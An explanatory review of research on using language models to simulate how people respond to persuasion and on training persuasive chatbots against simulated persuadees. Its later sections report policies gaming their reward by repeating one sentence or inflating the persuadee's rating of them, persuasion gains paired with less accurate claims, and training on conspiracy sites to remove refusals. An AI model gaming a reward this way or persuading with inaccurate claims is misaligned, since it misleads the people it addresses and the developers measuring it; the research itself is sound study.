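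The starting stance matters so much because most people moved little or not at all, so it provides most of the information a model needs to predict where someone ended up. Always predicting no change would give an error equal to the average size of people's shifts. The main results do not include this baseline, and without it, readers can't tell from the errors in the table how well the models predicted the effects of persuasion.

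A simulation with several rounds would soon lose the benefit of real starting stances. If simulated users on a social network read one another's posts and update their stances, each round after the first starts from stances the models produced. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk "simulation drift". They tested only one round, so they do not know how quickly the errors would build up.

### Rankings that match nobody's

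The tau values in the table are all close to zero, so knowing how a model ranked the comments was of almost no help in predicting how the participant had ranked them. Tau can be converted into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2

The share is 51% for Claude-Opus-4.6, which had the highest tau, and 48% for Llama. With 1,173 rankings per model, the sampling error in tau is about ±0.04, so none of the six models is likely to have a true tau as high as 0.1.

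This could mean that models don't know which comments people find convincing, or that people themselves disagree. Pohl and colleagues found some evidence of disagreement when they averaged the ranks people gave each of the 27 comments. The human averages were close to the middle, which happens when some readers put a comment first and others put it last. The models' averages were more spread out, because a model tended to favour the same comments whichever participant it was playing.

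The study does not report the average tau between one person's ranking and another's. A tau near zero shows that the models failed to predict the rankings, but without that average we can't tell whether anyone could have done better.

### The limit set by human disagreement

Models seem to do much better in a study that did measure agreement between people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) developed a way to generate arguments by choosing the structure and subtopic of each step. They used other models to judge the arguments, then compared one of these judges, GPT-5-mini, with people on 50 pairs of arguments, all in favour of banning single-use plastics. Each of 288 people chose the more persuasive argument in each of ten pairs, so every pair received about 58 human choices.

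GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority of people in 72% of the 50 pairs, while the typical reader did so 65% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model's 72% runs from about 58% to 83%, so the model may be no better than a typical reader at matching the majority. Two people chose the same argument only 56% of the time, but comparing the model with that figure is less fair, because a majority vote averages out individual tastes and is easier to match than a single reader.

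The 56% also limits how well any judge can predict single readers. Suppose that one argument in each pair appeals more to readers in general, and that each reader independently chooses it with probability q. Two readers agree if both choose it or both choose the other one:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.56

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.56 − 1)) / 2 = 0.67

So even a judge that always knew which argument most readers preferred would match a single reader only about 67% of the time. If the preference is stronger in some pairs than in others, the average match rate is a little lower, which fits the 65% that Bamberger and colleagues observed.

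GPT-5-mini's own agreement with single readers can be estimated from the published figures. When it sided with the majority, it agreed with about 65% of readers, and otherwise it agreed with about 35%:

0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.57

The true figure is probably closer to 59%, because the model matched the majority more often when the majority was large. That is slightly higher than the agreement between two people and clearly below the limit of 65% to 67%.

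The limit is much higher for predicting the majority. If each of 58 readers chose the more appealing argument with probability 0.67, the majority would almost always choose it. A judge that knew people's shared preferences would then score close to 100%, so 72% would leave much room for improvement. The real limit is lower because readers were almost evenly split on some pairs. In the 17 pairs where GPT-5-mini had given the two arguments moderately different scores, two people agreed only 51.5% of the time, so another group of readers might have produced different majorities.

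The study also found a correlation of 0.49 between the model's choices and the share of readers who preferred each argument. The correlation could not have reached 1, because the model could only choose one argument or the other and could not indicate how strongly readers would favour it. A judge that always sided with the majority would have scored roughly 0.85.

The researchers also report that in 84% of cases, the model agreed with the other readers at least as well as an individual reader did. Ties inflate this figure, because the model and the reader score the same whenever they make the same choice. The model falls behind only when it picks the less popular argument and the reader picks the more popular one. A judge that flipped a coin would fall behind about 33% of the time (0.5 × 0.65) and so score about 67%. A second human reader would score about 77%.

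The validation covers one topic and one judge, with arguments for only one side, all written by the same small model. Bamberger and colleagues chose the pairs by the gap between the judge's scores, not by length. Models that judge text tend to score longer answers higher, and longer replies also did better with people on ChangeMyView. Some of the agreement between the judge and people may therefore come from both rating longer arguments higher.

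### Applying the limit to the British rankings

The same calculation shows what the tau of zero could mean. An agreement of 56% between two people corresponds to a tau of 0.12, and one of 67% to a tau of about 0.35. In general, the best tau that a single ranking can achieve against individual readers is at most about the square root of the average tau between readers:

best possible tau ≈ √(average tau between two people)

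If the British participants agreed with one another as much as the readers of the plastics arguments did, a model that knew their shared preferences could have reached a tau of about 0.35, and the models' scores would be a clear failure. If the average tau between participants was only 0.01, the best possible score would be about 0.1, and the models would have fallen only slightly short of it. Pohl and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can calculate how much the participants agreed.

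This limit applies only to a judge that gives everyone the same ranking. The simulated readers could in principle have done better, because they had information about each participant, including their starting stance. For example, supporters of a basic income might rank comments in favour of it higher, and opponents might rank them lower. Two people chosen at random would then often disagree, but a model could still predict each person's ranking from their stance. The near-zero tau means either that people did not rank comments this way or that they did and the models failed to predict it.

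The material could explain part of the difference between the two studies. The plastics arguments all supported the same position, so readers could compare how well each was written. The Reddit comments often took opposite sides, which makes it harder to separate a comment's quality from the reader's agreement with it. The models' roles also differed, with GPT-5-mini judging the plastics arguments as itself and the models in the British study ranking comments as a particular person would.

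### From ratings to changes of mind

Both comparisons measure how persuasive people say a message is, which Noels and colleagues class as a proxy for direct outcomes such as a change of belief. GPT-5-mini's choices had a correlation of 0.49 with readers' preferences, as noted above, and the meta-analysis that Muir and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.42 between ratings and actual effects. If GPT-5-mini's choices were related to actual effects only through readers' preferences, their correlation with those effects would be the product of these two numbers, about 0.2. This estimate is rough because the two correlations come from different kinds of messages and measurements.

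*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) found that models' scores for how persuasive arguments were "did not correlate well" with scores based on changes in people's beliefs. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it and rated the claim again. To get the model scores, the researchers tried to have models reproduce this process. The study covered 56 claims on 28 topics, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions.

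Anthropic suggests that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with any argument, or lack the social understanding the task requires. It reports no correlation coefficient, and its models from that time are long obsolete.

The human scores were also noisy, because only three people rated each argument. Most participants either did not move or moved by a single point, so one person's answer could change an argument's score considerably. A standard formula shows how the number of raters limits the correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between messages:

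reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here, n is the number of raters per message and r is the reliability of a single rater. The highest correlation to expect, even from a perfect predictor, is the square root of the average rating's reliability. For the plastics arguments, a standard measure of agreement between readers was 0.118. If r was about 0.12 in Anthropic's experiment too, three raters would give a reliability of 0.29 and a highest expected correlation of about 0.54. With 58 raters, the limit would be about 0.94. Although r may be quite different in Anthropic's data, a weak correlation with the average of three people's ratings is not strong evidence that a model is a poor judge.

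### Forecasts for individual people

Predictions of whether one person will change their mind have been poor. For *Change My View?*, researchers cut off ChangeMyView discussions at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models how likely the original poster was to award a delta. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted into a probability. They scored the forecasts as follows, counting a delta as 1 and no delta as 0:

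Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the poster awards a delta and 0.64 if not. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.312 and the one with 8 billion scored 0.282, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

The researchers then used a small amount of data to adjust the forecasts, which improved the scores to 0.238 and 0.236. They compared these with a reference forecast that gives every discussion the average success rate:

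skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A positive skill score means the model forecasts better than the reference, which is the average success rate. Adjustment raised skill from −0.350 to −0.030 for the larger model and from −0.222 to −0.022 for the smaller one, so both were still slightly worse than the reference by this measure. The models are old, and newer ones might do better.

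In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), a model rates messages on features such as how interesting they are and how likely people are to share them. The researchers then train a separate statistical model on ChangeMyView outcomes to predict success from those ratings. The ratings can therefore be useful even if the first model can't estimate how much each feature matters to people.

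A forecast of one person's beliefs can look better when it is compared with other people's beliefs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* reports a study in which 76 people discussed the same statement with GPT-5 and rated several related beliefs before and after. It compared three kinds of simulated persuadee with real people who had started with similar beliefs. The error measure combined errors in the final belief in the statement, the final related beliefs and the changes in those related beliefs, on a scale where 1 is the full range of belief.

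| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Simulation that tracks linked beliefs | 0.143 |
| Model given a description of the linked beliefs | 0.145 |
| Ordinary prompted model | 0.145 |
| Another person with similar starting beliefs | 0.151 |

The first simulation uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with explicit probabilities that it updates after each message. None of the simulations did worse than another person, but this is a fairly weak test because one person's real response can be a poor prediction of another's, as the example of the ten readers shows. The differences are small, and the researchers describe the result as a pilot.

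Similar overall errors can hide very different responses to particular messages. The researchers replaced GPT-5's arguments with a single sentence stating that the claim was true or false, and repeated it every turn. The ordinary prompted model moved 7.6 percentage points more in response to this sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, its belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 3%. GPT-5's arguments hardly changed that, but the repeated sentence raised it to 92%.

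The simulation that tracks linked beliefs moved 6.9 points less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5. The researchers then ranked six persuaders (five recent models and the repeated sentence) by how far they moved each simulation. The sentence ranked second with the ordinary model, first with the model given a description of the linked beliefs, and last with the simulation that tracks them. The researchers assumed that the sentence would persuade people less than an argument would, but they did not test it on people.

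### Predicting the results of experiments

Models have done far better at predicting the average effects of experimental treatments. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants in the United States. They had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation across 476 effects was 0.85, as high as or higher than that of human forecasters.

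Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, reports that a version of the study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar has since appeared in *Nature*. Correlations were also high for experiments that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results do not explain the success. But the predictions overestimated the size of the effects, much as GPT-3 exaggerated the effects of populist news.

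Further training can also help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies that were not in the training data, the best model matched the distribution of people's responses 36% more closely. Although the training used individual answers, this result is about the group, and a model can predict the share of people who choose each answer without being able to predict which people choose it.

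### How far averaging explains the conflicting figures

The table orders the main comparisons by how many people's responses go into each human result.

| Source | Task | Human outcome | People per result | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl and colleagues | Respond as a particular person | Final stance | 1 | Average error 0.64 to 0.90 on a five-point scale |
| Pohl and colleagues | Rank comments as that person | Rated convincingness | 1 | Tau −0.04 to 0.02 |
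| Chen and colleagues | Judge whether a reply changed the poster's view | Delta | 1 | Kappa 0.08 to 0.18 |
| *Change My View?* | Forecast a change of view | Delta | 1 | Skill −0.03 and −0.02 after adjustment |
| Anthropic | Score an argument | Belief shift | 3 | Weak correlation, no figure given |
| Bamberger and colleagues | Choose the more persuasive argument | Reader preference | About 58 | 72% agreement with the majority, r = 0.49 |
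| Hewitt and colleagues | Predict the effect of a treatment | Average survey response | About 1,500 per experiment | r = 0.85 |

Models generally do better when each result covers more people, largely because averaging removes individual differences that a model has little chance of predicting. Averaging can also remove the model's own random errors, as GPT-5-Mini's accurate average stance in the British study shows.

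The results conflict less when the figures are put on the same scale. The best model on ChangeMyView was right about 59% of the time, and GPT-5-mini agreed with individual readers of the plastics arguments an estimated 57% to 59% of the time. The "slight" agreement on ChangeMyView and the 72% agreement with a majority of readers may therefore reflect similar ability, although awarding a delta differs from choosing between two arguments.

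Averaging does not explain the British rankings so easily. If a model puts the more popular comment first, it should agree with individual readers slightly more than half the time, and over a thousand rankings should be enough to detect that. Agreement was only 48% to 51%, so averaging the human rankings would not by itself reveal a strong match. The low agreement may instead come from the choice of comments, the instruction to play a particular person, or a lack of shared preferences among the readers.

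The correlation of 0.85 is high partly because of averaging and partly because the 70 experiments covered many subjects. It is easier to predict which of two very different treatments will have a larger effect than which of two similar leaflets will. Suppose that three leaflets about one subject raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, and three about another subject raise it by 11, 12 and 13. A model that predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first group and 13, 12 and 11 for the second has a correlation of about 0.95 across all six leaflets, but it ranks the leaflets on each subject in reverse order. A high correlation across experiments is therefore weaker evidence about the choice between leaflets than it seems, and the health agency would need to know how well the model ranks messages on the same subject.

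## What a policy trained on model persuadees would learn

A health agency that uses a model to compare two flu leaflets could also use one to train a chatbot. The chatbot would argue for vaccination with a simulated reader thousands of times, and training would shift its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to say, toward whatever moved that reader. A flaw in the simulated reader matters more in training than in comparing two leaflets, because training searches for the highest-scoring messages, including any that score well only because of that flaw.

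### The training loop

This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, repeats four steps:

1. The policy, which is itself a language model, reads the conversation so far and writes a message.
2. A model persuadee replies. Its own parameters stay fixed.
3. The researchers ask the persuadee for its belief. The belief shift becomes the policy's reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that messages with high rewards become more likely.

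Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, used this loop to train small models to argue about topics from ChangeMyView. Their persuadee was Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions that made it start out opposed to the claim. After each exchange, it rated its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, each from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). The researchers asked about both because a model may agree with two statements that contradict each other. They combined the ratings into one score between 0 and 1:

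agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

Suppose the persuadee partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its opposite (3). Its agreement is 0.5 + (1 − 3) / 8 = 0.25. If the next message makes it neutral about both, its agreement rises to 0.5.

The reward compares each change with the largest change that was possible in that direction:

reward for a rise = rise in agreement / (1 − agreement before)

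reward for a fall = −(fall in agreement) / agreement before

The rise from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore gets a reward of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. An equal rise from 0.75 to 1 gets the maximum reward of 1, because Han and colleagues consider it harder to strengthen agreement that is already high.

Smaller terms in the reward discourage bad formatting, long messages and repetition. The repetition penalty applies when more than 10% of a message's eight-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word) also appear in the policy's earlier messages. Copying an earlier message in full would lower the reward by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while moving the persuadee one step on one of its two rating scales, from an agreement of 0.25 to 0.375, raises it by about 0.17. Repeating a message word for word would therefore still increase the total reward if it moved the persuadee one step. In practice, repetition increased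 late in the basic version of the training, but only to about 12% of these sequences.

The full version, which gives the paper its name, adds information to the policy's prompt. The policy first lists three objections the persuadee might hold, and a small separate model estimates how strongly the persuadee holds each one. Policies trained this way repeated themselves less.

### The highest-scoring tactics

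Models and people can respond similarly on average and still differ on the tactic that training selects. Suppose a policy can use twenty tactics. Nineteen of them move models and people equally, by 1 point, 2 points and so on up to 19. The twentieth moves models by 20 points and people not at all. The correlation between the effects on models and on people is still 0.71, but training on models would select the twentieth tactic, so the policy would not persuade people.

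A policy could also transfer well despite a low correlation. Models might respond differently than people do to all the weak tactics, but still respond most to the tactic that works best on people. So anyone who wants to know whether a policy will work on people needs to test the tactics that score highest with models.

A more realistic example comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison of replies on ChangeMyView, where replies that used words absent from the original post did slightly better with people and slightly worse with models. From even odds, one more unit of this new content gives a success rate of about 53% with people and 48% with models. Training on models would therefore discourage new content, even though it helps with people. If the policy instead moved two units towards the poster's own words, its success rate would rise to 55% with models and fall to 43% with people, but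 the reward would reflect only the gain with models.

This calculation assumes that new content causes the differences, but the regression shows only a correlation. The assumption is safer for models than for people, because the training loop tests it only on models. The policy varies its wording, and if familiar words did not move the model persuadee, the reward would not favour them.

A policy that learned this preference might still persuade people, because length, the strongest cue in the comparison, works on both people and models. Making a reply one unit longer raises the success rate from 50% to 59% with people and to 58% with models. If the reply were also one unit closer to the poster's wording, it would succeed 56% of the time with people and 60% with models. The policy would still persuade people more often than the initial 50%, but it could have reached 63% by adding new content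 instead.

Training may prevent a policy from using that shared cue, however. Han and colleagues penalised messages of more than 200 tokens, which is sensible because a chatbot that persuades by writing ever longer messages is of little use. But once every message is near the limit, the policy can improve only through other features, and models and people may respond differently to those.

### Three simulated persuadees

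The highest-scoring tactic also depends on how researchers build the persuadee. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* tested three simulated persuadees against the same six persuaders, which were five language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5) and a one-sentence assertion repeated every turn. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each persuadee, covering 27 propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms.

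The researchers did not train any of the persuaders, but the rankings indicate what training would reward. The table's "for and against" column shows how much a persuadee's belief shift depended on which side the persuader took, on a scale where 1 is the full range of belief. The likeness score is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of how human the persuadee seemed.

| Persuadee | Rank of the repeated sentence | Gap between for and against | Likeness score |
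|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompted model | 2nd of 6 | 0.154 | 64.7 |
| Model with a description of linked beliefs | 1st of 6 | 0.236 | 64.2 |
| Bayesian network | 6th of 6 | 0.077 | 81.3 |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 80.0 |

A policy could outperform most of the recent models against either prompted model by learning to repeat one sentence. This tactic is so simple that the policy would probably find it quickly. The paper compares the general problem to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

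The prompted models also responded unevenly to the two sides of an argument. In one case, the model with the description of linked beliefs started with 0.01 support for restoring felons' right to vote, and GPT-5 raised it to 0.93. When the same persuadee started at 0.99, GPT-5's arguments against restoring the right did not move it. A policy trained on such a persuadee would get high rewards for arguing one side almost whatever it said, and would learn little from arguing the other.

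Rankings like these also matter for safety tests that use simulated people to estimate how persuasive a new model is. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse against the Bayesian network than against the prompted models, so how risky it appeared would depend on which persuadee the test used.

### How the Bayesian-network persuadee updates

The network for the proposition that social media are making people stupid includes the belief that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans. The persuadee handles each message in three steps:

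1. **Splitting.** GPT-5.4-mini divides the message into at most five separate points. It scores each point for its direction, its relevance to each belief, and its use of reason, emotion and credibility.
2. **Updating.** A fixed formula changes the probability of each belief that the point concerns, and the network passes the change on to the proposition.
3. **Replying.** GPT-5.4-mini writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

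For a point that supports a belief, the formula is:

push = (force / 3) × relevance × direction

new odds of the belief = old odds × (1 + push)

Each simulated persuadee responds to only one kind of appeal (reason, emotion or credibility), and force depends on how strongly the point uses that appeal. Direction is 1 for a point that fully supports the belief and 0 for a neutral one. For a point against the belief, the formula divides the odds instead of multiplying them.

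Suppose the belief about attention spans starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. A persuader makes a point with a force of 1, a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of 1. The push is 0.3, so the odds rise to 1.3 and the belief to 56.5%. Suppose also that the network gives the proposition a probability of 66% if the belief is true and 34% if it is false. The proposition then rises from 50% to about 52%:

0.565 × 0.66 + 0.435 × 0.34 = 0.52

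This formula helps explain why the repeated sentence did so badly. The scoring instructions exclude "mere assertions of opinion without explanation" from reason appeals, and a flat statement also contains little emotion or credibility, so it has little force. The persuadee resists bare repetition largely because the researchers designed it to.

The design may have a different weakness, because its formula does not discount a point that the persuader has already made. If GPT-5.4-mini gave the point about attention spans the same scores in all four turns, the odds would rise to 1.3⁴ = 2.86 and the belief to 74%, even though the persuadee would have learned nothing new after the first turn. A policy trained on this persuadee might learn to repeat one good reason instead of one bare claim.

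### Whether that persuadee is more human

The Bayesian-network persuadee scored slightly higher for human likeness than real people did, but GPT-5.4 gave those scores. It read each conversation with the persuadee's belief ratings and was instructed to consider message style as well as changes in belief. The prompt for the Bayesian-network persuadee asked for short, natural, conversational replies, while the prompts for the other two persuadees did not. Part of the 17-point difference may therefore come from how the persuadees wrote. The paper also reports using 50 conversations per group, although it lists only 32 in the human group it drew from.

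The three persuadees hardly differed in the more direct comparison with real participants' beliefs. The network is also less closely based on people than its structure suggests, because a Gemini model proposed the linked beliefs and a Llama-based model estimated how often an American adult would hold each combination.

The most useful comparison would be with people who had been shown the repeated sentence. But all the participants talked with GPT-5, which was not one of the six ranked persuaders, so there is no human ranking to compare with the simulated ones. The sentence would probably persuade few people. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, repetition had only a small effect on people who were already judging whether a statement was true, a task that resembles rating one's agreement after every turn. Still, the experiment shows only that the best persuader depends on which model is the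 persuadee, not which persuadee best predicts what would persuade people.

The researchers could test this cheaply by giving some participants the repeated sentence and others GPT-5's arguments. They already have the website for it, and they paid participants $2.50 for each text conversation.

Simulated persuadees can also fail in more obvious ways. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a policy to choose among 27 strategies for raising donations to Save the Children, with a Mistral model as the donor. The reward combined predictions of whether the donor would agree and how much they would give, with a penalty for donors who changed their minds. In an example conversation, the persuader asks how much the donor would like to give. The donor replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?"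 and explains how many children the money could feed. Because the simulated donor has taken on the persuader's role, its agreement is poor evidence of what the persuader achieved.

### Transfer to other models

A policy that exploited a quirk of one persuadee should do worse against others, so researchers often test trained policies on models that weren't used in training. The next table shows the results of such tests for Han and colleagues' policies, measured as the average rise in agreement over a conversation, in percentage points, across three collections of topics. "Basic" training uses the reward alone, and "full" training adds the predicted objections.

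| Persuader | Training | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama 3.1-8B (new) | Phi-4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Basic | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Full | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Basic | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Full | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Most of the gains carried over to the new persuadees. The exception was the Qwen persuader against Phi-4. Basic training made it 6 points more persuasive with the persuadee it had trained on but 5 points less persuasive with Phi-4. Full training only returned its persuasiveness with Phi-4 to about where it had started. The same training helped the Llama persuader against Phi-4, so Phi-4 being hard to persuade does not fully explain the result. Training can make a policy better at persuading one model and worse at persuading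 another, and the reward during training does not show the decline.

The strongest case for transfer comes from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They used their method, PROBE-RPO, to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on invented scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships. Each persuadee had a hidden profile that gave it a reason to resist, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings.

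The reward had two main parts. One depended on the outcome, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, with an adjustment for how well a model judge thought the persuader had argued. The other measured progress after every turn. The researchers put three yes/no questions to the persuadee: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open than before. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and kept the questions out of the conversation:

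belief = average of (probability of "yes" − probability of "no")

progress reward = (belief now − belief one turn ago) / 2

If belief rises from −0.8 to −0.2, the policy receives a reward of 0.3. These questions measure both how the persuadee rates the persuader and whether its position has moved, and one can change without the other. When the researchers used progress as the only reward, the policy won full acceptance in just 19.2% of 120 test scenarios. With outcomes as the only reward, it won 35.8%, and with a moderate weight on progress, 52.5%. Doubling that weight reduced the rate to 30.0%, even though the persuadee's belief rose as far as before. So even in the simulation, a policy can learn to improve the persuadee's rating of it without getting its agreement.

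PROBE-RPO trained only against Qwen3-14B. On 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance 52% of the time from that model, 75% from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% from Claude Haiku 4.5. With every persuadee, it beat all three untrained persuaders in the comparison. The rates are uncertain by roughly 11 to 13 points either way, but what the policy learned works on more than one model.

Transfer between models is still a much easier test than transfer to people. The new persuadees played the same kind of hidden profile under the same rules. One rule made a persuadee permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader had used more than twice without progress. The idea comes from psychology, but the researchers chose the threshold themselves. A policy that learned to switch strategies in time would do well with any model that followed the rule, whether or not people behave that way. Models also tend to agree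 with one another about persuasion more than they agree with people, as the ChangeMyView comparison showed. Liu and colleagues describe transfer to people as an open question.

Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 conversations and infer the persuadee's final opinion on the five-point scale. The experts' answers matched the model's stated opinion 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.725. This is good evidence that the model's ratings fit what it wrote, but it doesn't show whether the same arguments would have persuaded the experts.

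### More varied persuadees

One way to stop a policy from exploiting a single persuadee is to train it on several kinds. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, based theirs on mathematical descriptions of how people weigh evidence. The persuader played a prosecutor and the persuadee a court, with evidence from trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One of the descriptions, Grether's model, can be written as:

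new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a court gives even odds of guilt and then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The new odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A court that underreacts to evidence, with β at 0.5, reaches odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Persuaders trained against a mixture of such courts changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against courts following Bayes' rule. The advantage also appeared when the court was GPT-5-mini. Cheng and colleagues report that the policies learned to stress causal links, anticipate counter-arguments and use weak evidence more carefully.

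Their method has some support from human decisions. The researchers estimated α and β for real Old Bailey judges from their verdicts and gave those values to models. With these values, the stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than with only a description of the judge. This supports the simulated courts, but the gains from training were measured against models. A mixture of persuadees also helps only if it includes the ways people actually respond. Adding more persuadees that are all swayed by a repeated sentence would not teach a policy to avoid repetition.

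### The tactics that trained policies use

ToMAP's Qwen persuader relied less on authority after full training than before it. Han and colleagues, who had GPT-4o label its tactics, also found that it relied less on social appeals and rhetorical devices, used slightly more evidence, and more often looked for common ground, made concessions and answered objections in advance. This is evidence against the expectation that a policy trained on models would cite experts more and more if models defer to experts more than people do.

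This experiment doesn't isolate what a model persuadee rewards. The prompts instructed the policy to avoid unverified information, which would discourage invented experts, and instructed the persuadee to consider the quality of the arguments. The policy also received a list of likely objections, which would encourage it to answer them whatever the reward. But the experiment shows that studies of single tactics can't by themselves predict what a policy will learn. A physician's endorsement without reasons may change a model's answer to a medical question but add little to a debate in which the persuader can also give reasons.

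The PROBE-RPO policy learned to ask questions before arguing. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question about the persuadee's concerns. It then offered specific plans and asked for a decision. This strategy suits a persuadee with a hidden reason for resisting, since the policy has to find out what the reason is.

Studies by Hackenburg and colleagues and Argyle and colleagues found that deep canvassing and motivational interviews, which also begin by encouraging people to talk, were among the weaker strategies for changing people's political opinions. Opinions on immigration may differ from decisions about a medical treatment, where a practical worry can be the obstacle. Still, the comparison shows how a policy could learn a tactic that works on simulated persuadees but works less well on people.

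What a policy learns also depends on how it writes before training, because training can reward only the messages that the policy tries. Poungpeth and colleagues' audit from April 2026 gives an idea of that starting point. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. They labelled 7,657 model turns, and all but three contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. The models frequently appealed to logic and also relied heavily on framing, which appeared in 34% of turns.

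People used more negative emotion than the models did (by 10 percentage points) and more testimony from non-experts (by 8 points). Threats appeared only in the human comments, and time pressure was rare or absent in the models' replies. If a neighbour's account of being ill with flu persuades people best, a policy that seldom writes such accounts has few chances to learn this. Training on model persuadees might never correct this, particularly if they, like the policy, favour logical arguments.

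The models' habits varied somewhat with the topic. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53% of turns, compared with 20% overall. But the mix of techniques changed little across 15 styles of user reply, from argumentative to emotional. The audit measured ordinary conversations in which no one had asked the model to persuade, and a model can use other tactics when told to. Researchers training a policy could therefore prompt it to try a wider range of tactics at the start of training.

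### Training on people's responses

The alternative is to base the reward on people. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to train another version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicts how much the next message will change a person's belief. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted belief change. The persuader's parameters did not change.

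The reward model plays much the same role as a simulated persuadee, but the researchers trained it on people's belief shifts and then tested its effect on other people. It made two Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, had moved opinions by about 6 points and now moved them by about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that large companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their possible replies were so similar that using the reward model to choose among them made little difference.

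With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model probably selected for other qualities too. A reward based on people also doesn't make a policy honest, since the extra persuasiveness tends to come with less accurate claims.

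Training on human data does not always make a model more persuasive either. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, and this had no clear effect (0.26 points).

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. They trained a Llama model in three stages and tested it on 835 Americans, who rated their views on ten political issues before and after reading its texts. The first stage used conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model from refusing to write persuasively. The second trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's persuasion study, and the third trained it to prefer the arguments that had changed readers' ratings more. Adding the second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over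 the first stage alone, and adding the third increased it by only another 0.03.

The two studies used different baselines, which may partly explain why their results on imitation conflict. A model just trained on text from conspiracy websites probably produces weak arguments, so almost any training on sensible ones could improve it. The third stage may have failed because the data were noisy, since only three people rated each argument in Anthropic's study. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on far more conversations, which would have averaged out much of that noise.

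Training on models is attractive mainly because collecting tens of thousands of human conversations is expensive. A developer could train on models and then test on people the few tactics that the trained policy uses most. Training has pushed the scores of those tactics highest, so a difference between models and people would do the most damage there.
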